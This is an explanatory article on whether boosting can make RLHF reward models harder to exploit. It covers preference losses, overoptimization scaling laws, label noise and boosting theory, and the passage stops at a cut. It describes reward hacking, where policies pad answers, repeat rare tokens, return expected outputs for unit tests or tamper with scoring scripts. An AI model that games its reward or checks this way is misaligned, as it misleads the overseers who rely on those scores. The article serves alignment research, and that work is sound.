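# Boosting reward models against reward hacking

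## Reward models and how their errors are exploited

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgement when they tune a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score is only an estimate of what people want, so a language model trained to raise it can learn to produce responses that score well but serve people badly, which is called reward hacking.

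Boosting is a general method for reducing a predictor's errors. It builds the predictor as a sum of components, training each new component on the errors that remain. Whether a boosted reward model would be harder to exploit depends on where reward models make errors and what happens to those errors when a language model trains against the reward models.

### From human comparisons to a tuned model

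RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on example answers. Developers then collect comparisons, train the reward model on them, and optimise the language model against the reward model.

In the collecting step, annotators mark one of two responses to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected, which produces a preference pair. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response recommends a polite apology and supplies a draft, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal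 one.

A preference pair holds very little information about why one response was preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real pair in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The chosen one names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The chosen response is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which of these differences decided the choice.

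For the training step, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small "head" that produces one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength, and the probability that response y₁ beats y₂ is the strength of y₁ divided by the sum of the two strengths. With strengths written as eʳ, this becomes

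P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Zeng and colleagues also derive the formula by assuming that the annotator perceives each response's true value plus a random error and picks the response with the higher perceived value. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula above.

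Let m be the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The training loss for one pair is then

L = −log σ(m).

The loss is about 0.13 for a pair with a margin of 2, 0.69 for a margin of 0, and 2.13 for a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 3.5 has no meaning by itself.

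In the optimising step, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights towards whatever scored well. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and the coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert (2026) reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty.

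The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). Errors in the reward therefore have an exponential effect. If the reward model scores one response 0.5 too high and τ is 0.1, that response is e⁵, or about 148, times too likely at the optimum relative to correctly scored alternatives.

Developers can also apply a reward model without changing weights. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the starting model and keep the one with the highest reward. This also shifts the distribution of outputs, but not far. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. Best-of-N cannot return anything that the starting model would never write, but a larger N gives rare, wrongly scored responses more chances to be drawn and selected. Researchers like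 the method because they can increase the optimisation pressure simply by drawing more samples.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward model, without improving at what the reward was meant to measure. It requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well, including outputs that scored well only because of those errors.

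In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a severe case of reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Ten times per pass through the training prompts, they measured the learned reward and the win rate, which is how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the policy's response to the starting model's. The learned reward kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass, the policy won 0.37% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, where an unchanged model would have scored 50%. Its responses had more than doubled in average length. DeepSeek-V3 has biases of its own, but it is hard to attribute so large a drop to them. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the policy's learned reward fell and it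 won more often.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward has become better at getting a high score on both old and new prompts, but its higher scores no longer reflect progress toward the goal.

People also use the term "reward hacking" for models that exploit hand-written checks. When developers train a model to write code, they often reward it for passing unit tests, and it may learn to return the expected outputs for those tests alone or to tamper with the scoring script. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) puts the exploitation of tests and of reward models in one framework, since a test suite covers only some of a program's requirements and a reward model reduces many-sided preferences to one number. An engineer can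 fix a faulty test by rewriting it, but a reward model's preference for longer answers isn't written in any line of code, so developers have to correct it through data and training. Because boosting is a way of training a scorer, the discussion from here on covers only the exploitation of learned reward models.

### Measuring the turn

To find when a rising reward stops meaning better responses, researchers need to measure quality reliably throughout optimisation, but collecting enough human labels to do this is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth of the pairs for validation, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised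 a policy against a small reward model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model.

The learned reward went on climbing while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

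The coefficient α is roughly the rate at which gold reward rises at the start of optimisation, and β governs how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β with α fixed would double both the highest attainable gold reward and the distance a policy can move before gold reward starts to fall. The best-of-N formula held when Gao and colleagues ran the experiment to N = 60,000, after settling on it using data only up to N = 1,000. This test matters because they found the formulas by trial, which might otherwise make the fit suspect.

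Larger reward models had smaller β. More preference data also helped, but reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not increase gold reward at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The finding is compatible with Fu and colleagues' results, since a penalty that stops the policy before gold reward starts to fall will raise the final win rate without correcting the reward model's errors, whereas raising the peak itself requires a better reward model.

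*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits win rates, as judged by GPT-4, for methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. Wahi points out that an imperfect reward model need not make the true reward rise and then fall. If the model scores every response exactly one point too high, its ranking is still perfect and best-of-N does no harm. Depending on where the errors lie, the true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

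*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most direct successor. It uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on the gold model's labels, and best-of-N up to N = 8,192. The paper examines how the peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons in the training data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to determine. As M increased 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew in line with √log M, which rises by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest reward model, log M fits almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

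Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in gold reward over the starting model,

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit holds however one fits the reward model, so on its face it would bind a boosted one as well. But the proof assumes that each response's gold reward is an independent random draw, so that a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Reward models are useful precisely because responses do resemble one another, and the theorem is weak evidence about how much a better training method could gain from the same data.

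All these experiments use a gold model in place of human judgment, so they cannot show where its labels differ from what people want. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

### Three kinds of error

Reward models make different kinds of errors, which call for different remedies. One kind is chance error, which varies between training runs. If a developer trains the same reward model twice, with a different random initialisation of the head and a different order of examples, one copy may score a lentil soup recipe slightly too high and the other slightly too low. Averaging several independently trained reward models reduces this kind of error.

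Gao and colleagues work out what pure noise would do. Let the learned reward be the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed. Selecting responses for a high learned reward then selects partly for lucky errors, and the expected gold gain is only a fraction of the apparent gain:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, half of the apparent improvement is real. This fraction never drops below zero, so noise of this kind can reduce the real improvement but cannot make optimisation harmful. The downturn in the gold curve must come from something else, or from noise with a different distribution. The experiment cannot show how much of the total error is due to chance differences between training runs, because Gao and colleagues did not measure how much separately trained reward models disagree.

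Systematic error recurs in every run because it comes from the data or the model's design. Length bias is the standard example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality in preference data, and a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. A policy can then increase its reward by padding its answers. Retraining the reward model with a new random seed does not help, since the new copy learns from the same pairs. The 2024 paper on direct alignment found that lower-capacity models rely more on simple features such as length, which suggests that capacity matters as well as data.

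The remaining errors occur on responses unlike any in the training data. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because training accidentally gave them a high score. Annotators never compared such responses with sensible ones, so the training loss did not keep their scores low. Optimisation makes these errors more common because it moves the policy away from the responses the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues expect this to be the main reason gold reward starts to fall, though they offer it as an interpretation and did not isolate it in an experiment.

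During training, systematic error can become hard to distinguish from error on unfamiliar responses. A length bias may do little damage among answers of ordinary length. But once a policy has learned to pad, it produces answers longer than any the annotators saw, and at those lengths the correlation between length and quality no longer holds. The three kinds of error still leave different traces in a set of preference pairs, which are all that boosting has to learn from. The following sections cover which kinds boosting can reduce.

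## How boosting works on preference pairs, and what wrong labels do to it

Boosting builds a scorer in rounds. Let F_{t−1}(x, y) be the score that the sum of components gives to response y after t − 1 rounds. Round t trains one new component, h_t, and adds a fraction of it:

F_t(x, y) = F_{t−1}(x, y) + η h_t(x, y).

The number η is the step size. The starting scorer F₀ can be zero everywhere, or it can be an existing reward model. Each round goes as follows:

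1. Compute the margin of every training pair under F_{t−1}.
2. Give each pair a weight that depends on its margin, usually larger for lower margins.
3. Train h_t to rank the heavily weighted pairs correctly.
4. Multiply h_t by η, add it to the sum and leave it unchanged from then on.

Boosting algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the weights and choose the step size. The weights matter a great deal when some labels are wrong, because a low margin can result from either a bad scorer or a wrong label.

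### AdaBoost and RankBoost

Freund and Schapire (1996) introduced AdaBoost, the best-known early boosting algorithm, in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. AdaBoost learns to classify examples as +1 or −1 and starts with equal weights on all of them. If the first component is wrong on examples that hold 30% of the total weight, AdaBoost gives it a coefficient of ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42. It then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^0.42 ≈ 1.53 and every other weight by e^−0.42 ≈ 0.65. The misclassified examples now hold exactly half the total weight, so the next component has to give different answers from the first to do better than chance.

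*An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) adapted AdaBoost to rankings. Its algorithm, RankBoost, learns from pairs of items in which one should rank above the other. One application was recommending films to a viewer from other people's ratings. A component might score a film 1 if a particular person rated it above some threshold and 0 otherwise. A comparable component for a reward model could score a response 1 if it has more than 200 words.

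After each round, RankBoost multiplies each pair's weight by exp(−α_t · m_t), where α_t is the new component's coefficient and m_t is that component's margin on the pair. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The factors from successive rounds multiply together, so if the pairs start with equal weights, each pair's final weight is proportional to exp(−m), where m is its margin under the weighted sum of all the components.

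The exponential weights make it easy to bound the number of errors. A misranked pair has m ≤ 0, so e^(−m) is at least 1, and the share of misranked pairs cannot exceed the average of e^(−m). That average equals the product of the rescaling factors Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T. For components with scores between 0 and 1, let r be the weighted average of the component's margins. Setting

α = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

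gives Z ≤ √(1 − r²). Each round with r different from zero therefore lowers the bound on the training error. If r is negative, so is α, and RankBoost uses the component in reverse.

Several components can use the same feature with different thresholds, so if some coefficients are negative, their sum might raise a response's score as it grows to 300 words and lower it beyond that. Freund and colleagues were wary of this because it lets the sum form an arbitrary function of a single feature, and so overfit. They also built a version that guards against overfitting by keeping each component's cumulative coefficient positive. With word count as the feature, that version could never learn to lower the score of a response padded with extra words.

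*Margin-based Ranking and an Equivalence between AdaBoost and RankBoost* (Rudin and Schapire, 2009) shows that AdaBoost and RankBoost perform equally well on the training set in the long run when every item is either good or bad and every good item should outrank every bad one. Preference data for reward models lack this structure because annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and never compare answers to different prompts.

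### Gradient boosting on the Bradley-Terry loss

AdaBoost and RankBoost have the exponential loss built in. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) presented gradient boosting, a general method that works with other losses too. Gradient boosting finds the direction in which changing the scores on the training data lowers the loss fastest, then fits the next component to that direction.

For a pair with margin m, the Bradley-Terry loss is L = −log σ(m). The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

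dL/dm = −σ(m)(1 − σ(m))/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)).

The loss falls at the rate 1 − σ(m) as the chosen response's score rises, and at the same rate as the rejected response's score falls. The training target for h_t is therefore 1 − σ(m) on the chosen response and −(1 − σ(m)) on the rejected one. If a response appears in several pairs, its targets are summed. A regression tree can fit these targets by least squares. A neural component can instead minimise the Bradley-Terry loss of F_{t−1} + h_t directly, with F_{t−1} frozen.

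The quantity 1 − σ(m) is the pair's residual. Since σ(m) is the probability that the current sum assigns to the recorded label, the residual is the part of the label that the sum does not yet predict. It is close to 0 when the sum ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin and close to 1 when it ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin. The residual also equals e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), so it is nearly the same as RankBoost's weight at high margins. At negative margins, RankBoost's weight grows without limit, while the residual never exceeds 1.

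### One round by hand

Suppose the current sum gives three preference pairs, A, B and C, the margins 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. It ranks A confidently and B narrowly in the right order, and it ranks C wrongly. The new component lowers the score of responses that repeat themselves. In B and C the rejected response is the repetitive one, so the component has a margin of 1 on both. In A the chosen response repeats itself a little, and the component's margin is −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the round changes the sum as follows:

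| Pair | Margin before | Residual | Component's margin | Margin after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.12 | −0.5 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.73 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Total | | | | | 1.91 | 1.45 |

The total loss falls by about a quarter, although A gets slightly worse and C is still in the wrong order. A component can worsen A a little and still reduce the total loss because A's residual is small. Boosting lowers a weighted total, with no safeguard for pairs that the sum already ranks correctly.

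After the round, the residuals are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.62. C's share of the total has risen from 59.5% to 59.9%, so the next component can still reduce the loss most by correcting C.

### Weak learning, step size and stopping

Boosting can only continue while some available component does better than chance on the current weights, which is called the weak-learning condition. For preference pairs, a component's margins are first divided by the largest of them in absolute value. The component's edge is the weighted average of the results, using the current weights, and it lies between −1 and 1. The condition requires that in every round some available component has an edge of at least γ in absolute value, for a fixed γ > 0. In the worked round the edge is 0.85, which is very high. If a component's margins are all 1 or −1, an edge of 0.1 means that it ranks 55% of the weight correctly.

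Boosting can fit the training pairs even if each round has only a small edge. If the edge is at least γ in every round, RankBoost's bound limits the training error after T rounds to at most (1 − γ²)^(T/2). With 100,000 equally weighted pairs and γ = 0.1, about 2,300 rounds guarantee that the sum ranks every training pair correctly.

The condition can fail because no component measures what separates the remaining pairs. If the rejected answer contains a false date and the components measure only length and formatting, further rounds cannot correct the error. The condition also fails when labels contradict each other. Freund and colleagues allow the same two items to appear in the data in both orders, and no sum of components can rank both copies correctly, so the edge must eventually shrink towards zero.

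The step size η controls how far the sum moves along each component. In the worked round, the total loss is lowest when η is about 2.8. That step would reduce the loss to 0.63 and put C in the right order, but A's margin would drop from 2.0 to 0.6. With η = 8, A would end up in the wrong order and the total loss would rise to 2.13. RankBoost chooses a coefficient that approximately minimises its loss in each round. Users of gradient boosting often take a much smaller step, because a component fitted to a limited sample is partly wrong and a smaller step lets later components correct its errors.

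Early stopping limits the number of rounds. The developer sets some pairs aside, measures the loss on them after each round, and keeps the sum from the round with the lowest loss. Early stopping is not always necessary. In *Boosting the margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1997), test error usually did not increase even after a very large number of rounds. But AdaBoost is known to perform poorly on noisy data, and preference data are noisy.

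### How many labels are wrong

The worked example now gets a fourth pair, D, in which an annotator clicked the wrong button and marked a repetitive answer as chosen. The current sum ranks the two answers sensibly, so D's margin on the recorded label is −3. D gets about 85% of the total weight over the four pairs under RankBoost's exponential weights, and 44% under the logistic loss.

The component that penalises repetition has a margin of −1 on D. With logistic weights, its edge falls from 0.85 to 0.04 because D almost cancels the evidence from the other pairs. With exponential weights, the edge is −0.71, so RankBoost would give the component a negative coefficient and start to reward repetition because of one wrong label.

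Annotators disagree often enough for wrong labels to matter. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% between the labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. If each pair has one correct label and two annotators err independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% then implies an error rate of about 16%.

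This estimate could be too high or too low. Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste, and then neither label is wrong. But annotators can also share a bias. Ramé and colleagues note that labellers often rely on simple criteria such as length, bullet points and politeness. Two annotators who both favour the longer answer will agree, so their error will not show up in the agreement rate.

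Suppose that 16% of the labels are wrong at random, and that the sum has reached a margin of 2 on every correctly labelled pair and −2 on every mislabelled one. The mislabelled pairs now hold 58% of the weight under the logistic loss and 91% under the exponential loss. If no component can separate the mislabelled pairs from the rest, the next round only makes the sum less confident. Under the logistic loss, the two groups have equal total weight when the margin m on correctly labelled pairs is 1.66. At that point σ(m) is 0.84, the true share of correct labels, so the sum's uncertainty matches the label noise and its ranking is still right.

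This benign outcome requires components flexible enough to give every pair a suitable margin, but not so flexible that they memorise individual wrong labels.

### A worst case for convex losses

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved how badly boosting can fail when the components are not flexible enough. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

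- The loss is a convex function of the margin with a continuous derivative. It never increases, it has a negative slope at zero, and it approaches zero as the margin grows.
- The scorer is a weighted sum of fixed components with outputs between −1 and 1.
- Each label flips independently with the same probability ρ, where 0 < ρ < ½.

For every such loss and every such ρ, there is a data set of four examples and a pair of components for which minimising the loss on the noisy labels gives a weighted sum that misclassifies two of the examples. Another weighted sum of the same components classifies all four correctly, by a positive margin. More data would not help, because in the proof the booster already has the exact distribution of noisy labels. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the losses of AdaBoost, LogitBoost (a booster with the logistic loss) and MadaBoost among those the theorem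 covers.

Long and Servedio write about classification, but their construction carries over directly to preference pairs. Let each pair be described by how much the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in accuracy and in length. A flipped label swaps the two responses and so reverses both signs. The four pairs, for a small number γ, are:

- one pair with differences (1, 0), where the chosen response is far more accurate and equally long
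- two pairs with differences (γ, −γ), where it is slightly more accurate and slightly shorter
- one pair with differences (γ, 5γ), where it is slightly more accurate and a good deal longer.

A scorer that uses only accuracy ranks all four pairs correctly. With γ = 0.04 and 10% random label noise, the logistic loss is lowest when the coefficient is about 2.75 for accuracy and 4.50 for length. The two pairs with a shorter chosen response then have a margin of −0.07, so the scorer ranks them wrongly because purely random label errors have biased it toward longer responses.

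The scorer needs a large coefficient on accuracy to separate responses whose accuracy differs by only 0.04, but a large coefficient produces a very high loss on the flipped copies of the pair (1, 0). The total loss is lower if the scorer keeps the accuracy coefficient moderate and uses length to gain a wide margin on the pair (0.04, 0.20), even though this causes two small errors. Summed over the four pairs, the expected loss is 2.19 at this optimum, compared with 2.29 for the best scorer that uses accuracy alone.

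Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with components that output only 1 or −1. They generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples with 21 features and flipped 10% of the labels. Before the flips, a simple majority vote of the features classifies every example correctly. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, which limits the weight of any one example. Less extreme weights reduced the error, but all three algorithms stayed far above the 10% that the flipped labels make unavoidable.

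The theorem describes a worst case, using four examples that depend on the loss and the noise rate, so it does not imply that boosting fails on every noisy data set. It allows for algorithms that tolerate noise below a level that depends on γ, such as the "smooth" boosting algorithms that Long and Servedio point to. Real preference noise is also unlikely to be uniform, since annotators presumably make more mistakes on close or difficult comparisons.

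### The reply: blame the components

In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that the class of scorers that the components can form is at fault in the theorem, not the loss or the algorithm. They published the argument at a conference the following year under the title *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*. Many readers had blamed convex losses, although *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had already questioned whether the loss, the algorithm or a combination of the two was responsible.

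The logistic loss is "proper", which means that the true probability of each label minimises its expected value. With 10% noise, the true probability is 0.9 for every example in their construction, and a scorer that predicted 0.9 everywhere would classify all of them correctly. But a weighted sum of two linear features cannot predict 0.9 on all the examples at once, and the one that minimises the loss classifies no better than chance. Predicting 0.9 everywhere would give a total expected loss of 1.30 in the worked case, well below 2.19.

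Mansour and colleagues then built ModaBoost, a booster that follows the same general scheme as those in the theorem but can combine different kinds of components. It fails on Long and Servedio's data with linear components but recovers the true probabilities with decision trees or nearest-neighbour rules. Toy experiments with four losses showed the same contrast. A tree needs only one round because all the clean labels in the data are positive, so a constant prediction of 0.9 is correct.

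That shortcut doesn't work for a reward model, because a constant added to every score cancels out of the margin. A tree would have to split the responses finely enough to separate the chosen response from the rejected one in each pair. It could do this for the four pairs above if the responses all had distinct features, so the general point still holds, but the fix is harder than it looks in classification.

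The papers disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio say that their proof exploits the restriction to linear sums, and that an algorithm free to use any function could give all errors an equally low penalty. They also mention boosters built from branching programs, a relative of decision trees, that provably tolerate random noise. The theorem is a serious warning for a reward model that boosts linear heads on a fixed set of features, but it is much less informative about one that adds trees fitted to a language model's embeddings, or new adapters that change the features themselves.

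But flexible components bring back the risk of memorising wrong labels. Mansour and colleagues do not address this risk, since they assume training on the whole domain, with clean and flipped copies of every example, and explicitly leave generalisation aside. A preference data set usually contains only one label for each pair. If that label is wrong, a sufficiently detailed tree can isolate the pair and learn the error. Friedman's recommendation of boosted regression trees as especially suitable for "less than clean data" is encouraging, but he was not writing about human preferences.

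### Remedies and what they cost

Most remedies reduce the influence of pairs with very low margins. They help if those pairs are mislabelled. If the labels are right, the same pairs are the best evidence of where the reward model goes wrong. Suppose that D's label is correct after all, because the user asked for a song with a repeated chorus. The component that the sum needs is then one that recognises requests for repetition. If it has a margin of 1 on D and 0 on the other pairs, its edge is exactly D's share of the weight. The table compares it with the component that penalises all repetition:

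| Weighting rule | Edge of "repetition was requested" | Edge of "penalise repetition" |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.85 | −0.71 |
| Logistic | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, capped at 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Non-convex, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| D removed, logistic | 0 | 0.85 |

Lower in the table, the booster is safer if D is mislabelled but less able to learn from D if the label is correct. A rule that uses only the margin can't avoid this trade-off, because D's margin is −3 in both cases.

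**Capped weights.** MadaBoost uses a weight of e^(−m) for positive margins and a constant weight of 1 for negative ones. The cap prevents one extreme pair from dominating a round, but it does little when many pairs have moderately negative margins. With 16% of labels wrong, and margins of 2 for correctly labelled pairs and −2 for mislabelled ones, the mislabelled pairs still get 58% of the weight, the same as under the logistic loss. When hard pairs are correctly labelled, the cap slows their correction, because a pair that the sum ranks wrongly by 3 gets no more weight than one it ranks wrongly by 0.1. In the limit, capping gives every pair the same weight. Random label flips then no longer distort the direction of training, but the procedure also no longer concentrates on errors, which is the purpose of boosting.

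**Non-convex losses.** A loss that flattens out at very negative margins lets the booster ignore some pairs. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) notes that a noisy example with a large negative margin m has a loss of e^(−m) under AdaBoost and about −m under LogitBoost, and that a non-convex loss can be smaller still. Its algorithm was much more robust than either on the problem that Long and Servedio devised. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports similar experimental support for BrownBoost, an earlier non-convex algorithm, and adds a heuristic for setting its parameters. Both papers concern random flips. A non-convex loss also lets the booster ignore correctly labelled pairs that the reward model ranks very wrongly.

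Stopping boosting early can prevent it from memorising isolated wrong labels, because components trained early tend to capture patterns that many pairs share. But it also leaves rare but genuine patterns unlearned. In the worked example, stopping after one round would leave C in the wrong order. Early stopping doesn't protect against Long and Servedio's worst case either. They rotate their data so that the first component chosen already points to the bad solution, and the booster can reach it in one round. Limiting the total size of the coefficients fails too. If all margins stay close to zero, the loss is almost a straight line, and the booster gains about as much from widening a correct margin as from correcting an error.

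Held-out labels contain errors as well. For random flips, Mansour and colleagues give the relation

measured error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · true error.

With ρ = 0.16, halving the true error from 10% to 5% lowers the measured error only from 22.8% to 19.4%. The round with the lowest true error still has the lowest expected measured error, but a developer needs more held-out pairs to find it. If the label errors come from a shared bias towards length, the held-out pairs contain the same bias, and early stopping may select a round in which the sum has learned that bias well.

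A developer can filter the data by training a reward model and deleting the pairs that it ranks opposite to their labels by a wide margin. This works when the wrong labels come from stray clicks, but it can make a bias much worse. Suppose 1,000 pairs differ mainly in length, and annotators rightly preferred the longer response in 700 of them and the shorter in 300. A length-biased reward model ranks the 300 wrongly. If the developer deletes them, the longer response wins in every remaining pair, and a reward model trained on those pairs will have an even stronger length bias.

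Separating wrong labels from hard but correct ones requires information from outside the training pairs, such as more annotations. If annotators err independently 16% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 7% of the time, but voting does not remove a bias that all three share.

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted pairs to learn a weight for each training pair. The method calculates how a small change in a pair's weight would alter the finished model's loss on the trusted set, then raises or lowers the weight to reduce that loss. A pair with a very negative margin can therefore keep a high weight if learning from it reduces the loss on the trusted pairs.

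They tested this on ordinary reward models without boosting. The training data were about 155,000 preferences from users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and the trusted set held 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding. On a separate test set from the same domain, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578. The best filtering method in the comparison kept the pairs with the highest estimated effect on the trusted set, and it reached 0.619. Training with equal weights gave about 0.68, hardly better than the 0.69 a model would get by giving both responses in each pair the same score.

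The result favours weighting over deletion, but some of the gain probably comes from selecting pairs on technical subjects and not from detecting wrong labels. The calculation also has to follow training over many steps. When Driss and colleagues judged pairs by their effect over only one or a few steps, performance was significantly worse. A boosting weight based on the current margin uses even less information, since it doesn't measure whether fitting the pair would improve the scorer on anything else.

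## What can be added to a language-model reward model

Anything that assigns a single number to a response can be a component of a boosted reward model, from a small linear head to a complete language model. Larger components can correct more kinds of error, but they take more compute to run and are more likely to memorise their training pairs.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of boosting in the strict sense on a language-model reward model. In similar work, researchers have used boosted trees to score responses after training on single responses instead of pairs, trained a single correction on top of a finished reward model, and boosted language models for classification and reasoning.

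RMBoost, published in 2024, is a method for generating synthetic data, not a form of boosting, despite its name. A language model writes one response to a prompt, then writes another that is meant to be better or worse in stated respects. The resulting pairs are used to train an ordinary reward model.

A closer relative from robotics, *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), writes a robot's reward as a fixed prior reward plus a learned one. The prior can be an engineer's rough guess, such as the distance between the gripper and its target, and human preferences train only the learned part. This has the structure of one round of boosting, with the prior as the starting scorer F₀. The method sped up learning on simulated and real robot arms, and it helped in simulation even when the prior was a sensible reward with its sign reversed. The learned part can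 therefore correct a bad prior, at least on tasks where the robot's state contains what the reward depends on. A language-model reward model has to extract that information from text, so the choice of component matters more.

### Linear heads on frozen features

The cheapest candidate is another reward head. In the standard design, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it, the language model turns a prompt and response into a vector of features z, and a linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

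r(x, y) = w · z(x, y).

If the developer freezes the language model, z stays the same in every round. A boosted sum of T heads is then

η w₁ · z + η w₂ · z + … + η w_T · z = η (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T) · z,

which is just one linear head. Suppose the existing head has a weight of 2 for accuracy and 1 for length, and boosting adds half of a new head with weights of 1 and −1.6. The sum has weights of 2.5 and 0.2, and the developer could have trained that head directly.

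Boosting linear heads therefore adds no expressive power. It also doesn't lower the attainable training loss, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights and ordinary training can bring a single head's loss as low as any boosted sum's. Stopping the boosting early keeps the weights small, which can help when labels are noisy, but weight decay or early stopping on a single head has much the same effect.

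Averaging linear heads has the same limit. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads on one copy of Gemma-2B-IT, a small open language model. Each head has 2,048 trainable parameters, and the average of all ten is equivalent to a single head of the same size. The ten heads are still useful because the variance of their scores gives an estimate of how uncertain the reward is. Boosted linear heads don't provide this estimate, since each one is only a partial correction to the others.

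A useful component must therefore be non-linear in the existing features, or read different features.

### Boosted trees on frozen embeddings

Decision trees are non-linear and take little compute to train. Their input can be an embedding, the vector of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text.

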